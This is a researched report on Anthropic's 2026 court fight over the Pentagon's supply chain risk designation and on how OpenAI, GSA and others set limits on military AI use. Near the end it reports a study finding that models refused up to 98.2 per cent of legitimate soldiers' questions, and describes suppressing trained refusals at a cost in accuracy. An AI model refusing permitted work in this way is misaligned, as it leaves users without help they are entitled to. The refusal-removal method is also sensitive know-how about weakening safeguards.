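On 9 March 2026 Anthropic challenged its designation in two courts. By the end of September it had won in one and lost in the other, partly because Hegseth had used two statutes that define a supply chain risk differently.

### Two statutes and two courts

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a globalised IT industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. It lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used to gather intelligence, command troops or operate weapons. A Senate report from the time described the danger that suppliers would introduce counterfeit or malicious code and other defects. In 2012 the Pentagon's own instructions listed the likely culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other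 hostile elements".

The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The table compares the decisive words.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | The first two of these, or "manipulate" a product's design or operation |
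| The effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | "deny" the product's function, among other effects |
| Where a firm can challenge a decision | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit |

A foreign agent who hides malicious code in a military radio fits both definitions. The older definition is hard to apply to an American firm that sells a radio and tells buyers it cannot transmit on police frequencies, because such a firm does not look like an adversary or a saboteur. Whether the firm fits the newer definition depends on what "manipulate" means.

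Under the 2018 Act, a firm must challenge a designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic contested the other designation before Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco. In the same lawsuit, it challenged Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors.

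### The injunction of March 2026

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends disputed measures until the court decides the case. She did not require the department to use Claude, and it could still lawfully switch suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. The administration removed the label and allowed its employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

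In court, the government's lawyers retreated from much of what Hegseth had announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said that the designation under the older statute did not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers. A contractor could also use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the department forbade that on some other basis. The lawyers eventually conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all dealings with Anthropic.

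### Why Lin set aside one designation

Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided the case on 27 August without a trial because the evidence left no important fact in dispute. Michael had written in his memorandum that Anthropic's terms would give the company "an operational veto" and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin rejected that argument, concluding that Congress had aimed the definition at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had been open about its two restrictions, putting them in writing and arguing for them in emails to Michael.

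The government replied that Anthropic's hostile statements, together with its question about the Maduro raid, suggested that the company might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found nothing to support that inference. Many defence software firms could hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining ground was the government's lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

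Hegseth had also skipped safeguards that Congress had attached to the power. The law required him to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. Under the department's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. He said reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the job.

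Lin also concluded that the stated reason appeared to be a pretext. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael's memorandum justifying it was dated the following Monday. Nobody in the department had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before then. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and government lawyers later said that live access was not the department's "true concern".

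Lin gave some weight to the government's talks with Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model that could help defend computer networks. The talks are weaker evidence than the dates, because officials could distrust a firm's software in a weapon and still want its help in finding security flaws, though the government didn't offer this explanation in court.

Lin's ruling on free speech went further than the statute. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a firm for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway. Lin relied on Hegseth's announcement, in which he complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and on Michael's charge that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

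The government answered that a quiet refusal would have led to the same result. Lin was not persuaded, since the department had worked under the restrictions for two years while praising Claude. She also cited a government filing that described a fear of secret changes to the model regardless of the department's contractual rights, and inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided that result by signing. That may not follow, because the refusal to sign may have made officials suspicious.

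At the hearing, a government lawyer would not say whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President.

Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, which might have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that the company could access a model already in use. Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

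### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other

The appeals court had been less receptive from the start. On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while they considered it. In an order quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to "a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war. But they also said Anthropic "raises substantial challenges" and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to SupplyChainBrain, and they expedited the case.

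At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth's decision (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). After Lin's August ruling, the department told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

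On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one, in case No. 26-1049. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the opinion's main passages. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older statute, but thought the 2018 definition was broader.

The majority held that a firm can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". This makes some sense, because the maker's good intentions don't help a commander whose system refuses an order in the middle of an attack.

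The problem is that the definition then covers a lot of ordinary engineering. Suppose a firm programs its drones to land when the battery falls to 10 per cent, and the Army wants to fly them until the battery runs out. The firm has shaped how the product operates and denied the Army a function. It would meet the definition even if it had been open about the limit, though officials would still have to justify excluding the firm.

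Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Lin had found that influence less alarming because the department tests each new model and decides when to install it.

They disagreed mainly about how much protection testing gives. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models leaves little time to look for a hidden change. But every AI supplier trains its own models, so this risk doesn't explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. Officials must have thought that a firm that insisted on its restrictions was more likely to misuse its control over its models.

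Hegseth could have barred Claude from particular systems and kept it elsewhere. The majority accepted that he could instead make "a clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use of Claude by each of the department's main contractors. That is reasonable for a department with thousands of suppliers, but it also means that an office using Claude to summarise maintenance reports loses the model because of a dispute over two uses it never intended.

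The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting regulation.

The two courts considered somewhat different speech. The majority addressed Anthropic's support for regulation, while Lin was more concerned with its public refusal of the department's terms. The timing supports the majority's account more than Lin allowed. Two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation only if Anthropic rejected the term. But the press had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and Hegseth's attack on the company's "ideology" is hard to explain if he cared only about a contract term.

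The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint that it had received no advance notice. It said that officials had needed to move quickly, and that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since responded and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. Hegseth's order that the company keep supplying Claude for up to six months weakens the claim of urgency. In August the D.C. Circuit had taken a stricter view of notice in a case about Hesai, a Chinese firm that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court said, as quoted by Lin, that it "cannot presume" that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

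### Henderson's reading

Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Judges often interpret a doubtful word in a list by looking at the words around it, and "manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that Congress did not mean the Act to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

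The change of wording between the statutes counts against her. Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert" in 2010 but "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, presumably to widen the definition. But Congress could have meant to cover more people, such as a dishonest employee with no link to a foreign power, without covering a firm that openly announces its terms. It would also be odd for Congress to specify "maliciously" in one part of the list if any interference were enough.

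Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, the firm that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". An ordinary supplier that refuses a term expects to lose the sale. If it can also lose its other defence business, it is more likely to accept poor terms in silence, as Tillipman fears.

### Outside briefs and the request for a rehearing

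Almost all the outside groups that filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic. They included former military leaders, Catholic moral theologians, and, in a personal capacity, employees of OpenAI and Google, which stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. A group of 149 former judges argued that "national security" is not an exception to ordinary judicial review, according to their law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued that the designation ignored the plain meaning of the 2018 Act and lacked an "intelligible principle", the guiding standard Congress must supply when it delegates power.

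The docket lists one brief for the government, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the department must be able to make demands of a firm its missions depend on. This is a good argument for replacing Anthropic, but it does not show that the department also had to stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

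On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out the company's four arguments:

- The majority's reading gives the defence secretary and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility.
- Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required and justified this with one sentence about urgency.
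- An American company received less procedural protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations", which the court's earlier decisions entitle to advance notice unless the government shows a particular need for speed.
- The majority found no retaliation despite Hegseth's own words, while Lin found direct evidence of it.

The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's findings on speech give the other judges reasons to rehear it.

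### Declining a contract and excluding a firm

Lin thought the department was free to choose a supplier with better terms. The majority treated "any lawful use" as a term the department could insist on, but did not say that every contract already included it by law. Neither court held that a contractor may never restrict how the military uses its product, or decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

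The rulings differ over what the department may do to a firm that refuses. Suppose the Navy turns down Claude for a $5 million ship maintenance project because it dislikes Anthropic's terms. Anthropic loses that project but can bid for the next one, and a shipyard can still hire it as a subcontractor on Navy work. If the department excludes Anthropic, the company can neither bid nor work as a subcontractor on Navy projects. Anthropic told Lin that if the designation and the associated restrictions stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. The government did not rebut this estimate.

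Under Lin's ruling, the older statute does not allow the department to exclude a firm merely for holding out over contract terms. The September ruling allows this under the 2018 Act, at least if the firm makes an AI model and will keep training new versions. The majority's reasoning is harder to apply to a firm that restricts use only by contract. A truck maker whose contract forbids the Army to use its trucks against protesters cannot alter the trucks after delivery, so it is not obvious what the maker would be manipulating. Anthropic's two restrictions were also only contract terms, but the majority was concerned about what the company might train into the next Claude.

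## The contracts that OpenAI, Google and others signed

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused. It also announced three "red lines" that ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. Because the first two are close to Anthropic's own restrictions, observers suspected that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker than the ones Hegseth had just rejected, or even "completely toothless", according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. The published terms support this suspicion for weapons, but less clearly for surveillance.

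### Autonomous weapons and a dated directive

OpenAI published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may not use the model to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". How much this forbids depends on how often those rules require human control.

The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." A commander can meet this requirement by deciding to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets.

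Suppose the Navy wants a model to direct drones that search a stretch of sea and attack any ship they identify as hostile. Senior officials have approved the weapon, and a commander studies the area before launching the drones. If the directive allows this, OpenAI's clause apparently does too. Anthropic's restriction would probably have prohibited it, because no person chooses the individual targets.

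The contract also cites the 25 January 2023 version of the directive, which requires rigorous testing of AI in such weapons before deployment. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department could not loosen the limits by changing its own rules. This soon mattered because, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), President Trump signed a national security memorandum on 5 June, NSPM-11, that gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive.

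If a new version required less testing, OpenAI could cite the date in the contract and insist on the old tests. Its case on human control would be weaker, because the published sentence about that refers to "Department policy" without a date. Tillipman points out that the public cannot assess how the freeze works without seeing the full agreement.

### Two phrases in the surveillance clause

OpenAI and the department had negotiated the deal in a few days. Tillipman recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted it was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. By 2 March the company and the department had added a promise that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody would "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

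The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could refer to the laws that support the ban. It could also limit the ban to surveillance that those laws already prohibit. Under that reading, OpenAI gained little beyond a contractual claim if the department broke the law. Tillipman favours the second reading because the rest of the published text also defines its limits through laws and policies that the government interprets.

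In another sentence added in March, however, the department accepts that the limit covers deliberate tracking of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Agencies can lawfully buy much of this information, which was Amodei's main worry. On its face, OpenAI won a restriction that goes beyond the law, days after the department had reportedly asked Anthropic to delete a clause on bulk data. The government could reply that this sentence only explains the one before it, and so covers only what the applicable laws forbid.

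The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. If an analyst asks the model to trace the people who finance a foreign militia, the answer might include the movements of 300 Americans who once stayed at the same hotels. The analyst did not set out to monitor them, so the department could say it had kept its promise, even if the result was predictable. Tillipman thinks the exception "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance to include such by-products or requires special handling of them.

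The department had a fair reason to want the word "intentionally" in the contract. Foreign intelligence work often picks up information about Americans by accident, and without the word OpenAI could allege a breach each time. But Anthropic had told the court that its model might collect too much by accident, and with the word included, most such accidents would not breach OpenAI's contract.

OpenAI also said it had been assured that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. The two sentences it published from the contract in March do not include this assurance. The Intercept (2026) complained of "muddled messaging" that raised more questions about how far OpenAI would go to please the government.

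### Filters that OpenAI runs

OpenAI relies on technical controls at least as much as on the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, behind what it calls a "safety stack". The stack includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden kinds, which OpenAI runs and updates itself. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

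OpenAI says this gives its agreement more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim is plausible on the technical side, because Anthropic could not see what military users typed into Claude Gov or block a request, whereas OpenAI says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. However, Anthropic's written bans did not depend on what the law or the department's policy already required.

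The company also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a copy of the model on board. This makes sense for a drone that may lose its radio link. It is less convincing for a laser that defends an air base and is wired to the network. That laser could send its sensor data to the cloud and get a target back unless OpenAI's filters blocked the request.

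Tillipman suggests that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes the risk of a supplier disabling the model during an operation. That explanation fits the contract terms, which leave interpretation to the government, but not the filters. A company that runs live filters has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had over a model already installed on military systems. Perhaps the department trusted OpenAI more. Altman told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and said that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's technical expertise but not its views on whether a military action was a good idea.

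Nobody has publicly settled what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. Suppose a military lawyer approves a search of purchased records for a suspected foreign agent, and a classifier rejects it as domestic surveillance. The department can point to the words "all lawful purposes". OpenAI can answer that the same sentence requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and that it kept "full discretion" over its filters. The department might then reply that those protocols are its own.

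While they argue, the request stays blocked, and the analyst has to either use another model or wait for OpenAI to change the filter. Hegseth's January instruction to use models free from usage policy constraints suggests that the department would expect OpenAI to give way. Altman seemed to expect friction. He hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and predicted that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

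OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke it. But Tillipman notes that the company has not said what kind of contract it is. Under an other transaction agreement, OpenAI's right to terminate would depend on what the two sides had negotiated. Even a clear right to terminate would apply only after the forbidden use had taken place.

### Eight firms on the classified networks

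On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. It named seven firms in the morning and added Oracle later that day, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, the NVIDIA-backed start-up Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

The department described the purpose as "lawful operational use" but released no contract terms with the announcement. Oracle (2026) used a similar phrase, "lawful use", in its own statement. OpenAI's February contract also allowed all lawful purposes and still contained limits, so these phrases do not show that the firms gave up every restriction.

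The announcement leaves open whether Google has any written ban on surveillance or autonomous weapons, whether it runs its own filters, and whether it can withdraw if it objects to a use. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that news of Google's agreement had come out earlier that week. Google had already dropped its public pledge not to build weapons, so any remaining limit would have to come from the contract, Google's current policies or the product itself.

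Having eight suppliers also weakens each one's position. The department said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", and a firm whose filter blocks too much may lose work to one whose filter blocks less. NSPM-11 is a more direct threat because it instructs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). That phrase could apply to a firm that repeatedly refused lawful military requests.

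### The civilian clause that GSA softened

In March 2026 GSA proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the proposal, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require a vendor to retrain its model or alter its weights, the numbers set during training.

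A vendor probably could not always obey both sentences. It can switch off a separate filter that blocks requests to track someone, but if the model learned to refuse such requests during training, the vendor may have no way to turn the refusals off, and GSA had said it need not retrain the model. The law firm Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that GSA had not made clear what counted as a discretionary policy, and that safety behaviour from training is difficult to separate from the rest of a model. The retraining exemption might have encouraged a vendor that wanted to keep a restriction to train it into the model.

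The last paragraph of GSA's draft let an agency and a vendor revise the licence terms for a particular order. An agency could therefore still have agreed to a restriction, but the vendor would have needed its agreement for each order. ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), a public comment of 2 April, expressed "grave concerns" about the proposed terms, including the licence.

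GSA removed the any-lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals from its June draft. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the new licence covered only the purposes in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence in August. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the draft's "unbiased AI principles", as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

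GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the clause at the end of September, effective 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the changes from the June draft, which do not include a return of the ban on refusals. The government may now suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed this only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. Vendors must also report any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails within seven days, which suggests that GSA does not regard guardrails only as obstacles.

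The clause overrides a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The override matters less with the June licence than it would have in March. If an agency orders a chatbot to answer questions about pensions, a vendor's ban on tracking individuals doesn't conflict with the order. But if the vendor accepts an order for matching phone locations to names, it can hardly rely on the ban afterwards.

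The clause is a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of comments. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. On 27 October, a month after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that federal agencies would get 40 per cent off usage-based prices for Claude.

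### Who decides, and when

The table compares the arrangements. For OpenAI, it separates the written terms from the filters, because a different party controls each.

| Arrangement | Who interprets the limit | Who enforces it | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov | Anthropic claimed a say over new exceptions | Anthropic, through its contracts | After it learns of a breach | A legal claim, or no new models |
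| OpenAI's written terms | The department first | OpenAI, by disputing the use | After the use | Termination, or whatever else the agreement allows |
| OpenAI's filters | OpenAI | OpenAI | Before the user gets an answer | The user gets no answer |
| The other seven firms' agreements of May 2026 | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
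| GSA's March draft | The agency, unless an order kept the vendor's limit | The agency, against a vendor whose system refuses | During the contract | Suspension of use, or action for breach |
| GSA's June licence | The agency first, from the scope of the order | The vendor, by filing a claim | After the use | Usually money |

### Bills in Congress

The 2027 defence bill could change the effect of these contracts without mentioning them. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version that would write the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the department would have to keep records of how the weapon selected its targets. The committee's version would also ban the use of AI for any decision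 to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Because OpenAI's contract forbids what the law forbids, a stricter law would make the contract stricter too. If a statute required manual control, the company would have a much better argument that the law "requires human control" of the Navy's drones. The statute would also bind the department when it used Google's model or one it had built itself.

The House wrote a looser version, which would give the department a year to update its policy and leave more details to officials. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

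Both Liang and Basumallik et al. describe duties that these bills would give the department, but neither describes a rule on whether a contractor may restrict how the military uses its product. Liang found the Senate committee's text on domestic surveillance less specific than rival proposals from Democratic senators.

A separate bipartisan Senate bill from October deals more directly with AI contractors. It would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Because the guidance would be voluntary, OpenAI and the department would still have to settle any dispute over a blocked request themselves.

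## Should software with built-in safety conditions be treated differently?

Congress has not decided whether the maker of an AI model may limit how the military uses it, so people on both sides of the Anthropic dispute argue from general principles. Some think the maker of any system should have no say in how it is used once the military has bought it. Others think an AI model differs enough from a gun or a truck that its maker should keep some control, at least over safety.

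The missile attack that Emil Michael described to Pirate Wires is a good test of these arguments. Suppose a radar detects 60 fast objects 90 seconds before they reach a base. Twelve are warheads and the rest are decoys or debris. Interceptors need 40 seconds to reach them, which leaves 50 seconds to choose targets. An officer who spent five seconds on each object would need five minutes. An AI model could sort all 60 in time, but might get some wrong.

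### The case for one rule

1. Elected officials must decide when and how the country uses lawful force.

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks what should decide how a model may be used, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. He adds that nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that the public cannot remove him. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

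Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, argues in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026) that democracy requires elected leaders to decide on national security, but does not require anyone to supply a product for whatever purpose the government chooses. In *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, the economist David Henderson compares Anthropic to a young man who stays out of the army because he dislikes what it might ask of him, and points out that nobody elected the young man either.

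Henderson's comparison works less well after the young man enlists, because a soldier can't choose which lawful orders to obey. Thayer objects to a firm that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto". But Anthropic stated its restrictions before the department came to depend on Claude, and the department accepted them. Elected authority gives officials a good reason to refuse such terms or change supplier, but a weaker reason to keep the product and discard the terms.

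Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI firms restricting military use as to oppose it. This weakens the claim that the restrictions are undemocratic, but a poll has no legal force, and people might answer differently if the question described an attack with 60 incoming missiles.

2. A commander must be able to rely on the tool.

An officer with 50 seconds to choose targets does not have time to ask a company for permission. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) adds that the government may treat "uncertainty" and "conditionality" as supply problems in themselves.

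Commanders work with limits all the time. A pilot who knows the maximum takeoff weight plans the load around it, and a base whose AI contract excludes missile defence can install a different system beforehand. Wiblin notes that Anthropic could not have suddenly cut off the military's access to Claude, even if it had objected to an operation.

That answer assumes that everyone agrees where the limit lies. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, doubts that they would. In a post quoted by Stratechery, he asks what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive", and how to classify defending an asset during an offensive action. Anthropic's ban covered weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. If the model lists 12 targets and an officer approves them all with one button, a person is arguably still in the loop but has not really checked anything, and lawyers could argue at length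 over whether the ban applies. The need for reliability therefore counts heavily against vague restrictions, but much less against precise ones.

3. The contractor lacks the facts of the operation.

Michael could not foresee every exception his department might need, and a supplier knows even less. Trope points out that officials often can't discuss their plans with a firm that lacks a security clearance, which can take more than a year to obtain. In the missile attack, the model's developer would not know what the base contains or whether friendly aircraft are nearby.

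The officer is also ignorant, but about the model, because AI developers tend to keep their models a "black box", in Trope's words, to protect their trade secrets. The developer may have seen its model confuse a certain kind of decoy with a warhead, and the officer would have no way of knowing.

But the maker can share that knowledge without keeping the decision. *Boyle* gives contractors a reason to share it, by protecting them from liability if they warn the government of the dangers they know. Because the contractor understands the model but not the operation, there is good reason to require it to disclose those dangers without letting it decide how the model is used.

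4. Existing law is limit enough.

An "any lawful use" clause leaves every statute and treaty in force. Shooting down missiles aimed at one's own base is about as clearly lawful as military force can be, so the clause would let the officer use the model without any legal argument.

Other uses are less clear. Trope asks who would decide what counts as lawful, and whether the decision could come after the operation, when an objection would be useless. A defender of the single rule can reply that all military force raises this problem, since a court or an inquiry may judge a bombing raid months later, and nobody concludes that the bomb's manufacturer should have approved it. Contracts also leave gaps. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners.

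Thompson's main argument, which does not depend on any of these premises, starts from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI becomes that powerful, Thompson argues, a firm that insists on controlling it is building a rival to the state, and no government will tolerate that. He concludes that Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

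Wiblin replies that this may predict what powerful states do but does not show that they are right to do it. He also doubts that it explains what happened. If the government had feared private AI power, it would presumably have tried to regulate every AI company, including those that accepted its contract terms, but instead it punished one firm for refusing them.

### The case for different treatment

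1. A model may be unreliable outside its tested uses, as an aircraft is outside its limits.

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that Claude, like all AI models, can produce wrong answers and behave unpredictably. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how models handle questions they should not try to answer. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the military. One of their question sets included many that nobody could answer. Some used invented terms, and one asked about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without saying which carrier.

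The 31 public models seldom replied that they lacked the information, and none did so for more than 12.4 per cent of the questions. DeepSeek R1 answered 67 per cent and said it lacked information for 1.6 per cent. The researchers did not count the unanswerable questions, so these figures are not error rates, and models released since then may do better. But the figures suggest a danger for missile defence, where the enemy may launch something unlike anything the model was trained on. The officer would want the model to report that it doesn't recognise the object.

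The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because engineers find a maximum takeoff weight by testing and can state it in tonnes. Amodei called current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but did not say what error rate would be low enough. Weapons that fire automatically are also not new. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun from the 1980s that defends ships against missiles without human help.

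Phalanx does one job, though, which the Navy can test. A general model can attempt thousands of tasks that nobody has tested. If the base's model has faced at most 40 objects in trials, its performance against 60 is unknown, which is a reason to run more tests before anyone relies on the model.

2. A model's refusals are part of how its maker trained it, and are hard to remove cleanly.

EdgeRunner also asked US Army veterans to write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model would probably refuse. Some public models refused nearly all of them, up to 98.2 per cent. An open OpenAI model that EdgeRunner had already adapted for military work still refused 96.7 per cent, almost exactly as many as the original. The company then suppressed the adapted model's refusals to different degrees and measured how much worse it became at other military tasks.

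| Version of EdgeRunner's model | Veterans' questions answered | Average fall in scores on military tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3.0% | – |
| Moderate change | 69.5% | 2.0% |
| Larger change | 88.2% | 7.1% |
| Change with the most answers | 93.1% | 14.3% |
| Most extreme change | 82.7% | 34.2% |

The damage also varied by subject. The version that answered 93.1 per cent scored 24 per cent lower on questions about the C-130 transport plane but only 4 per cent lower on cyber questions. The researchers looked for a pattern in the new mistakes and found none. The reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often.

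These results suggest that not every refusal is a safety condition. A maximum takeoff weight prevents dangerous flights, whereas these models refused questions that the veterans considered legitimate. A maker can also train a model differently from the start. Claude Gov will work with classified documents that the ordinary Claude may refuse to handle, and a second EdgeRunner model, built on one from the French firm Mistral, answered 63.7 per cent of the veterans' questions. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend training a military model from the start without the examples that teach these refusals, while keeping other safety behaviour. EdgeRunner would profit from that advice, but the company's figures do support it.

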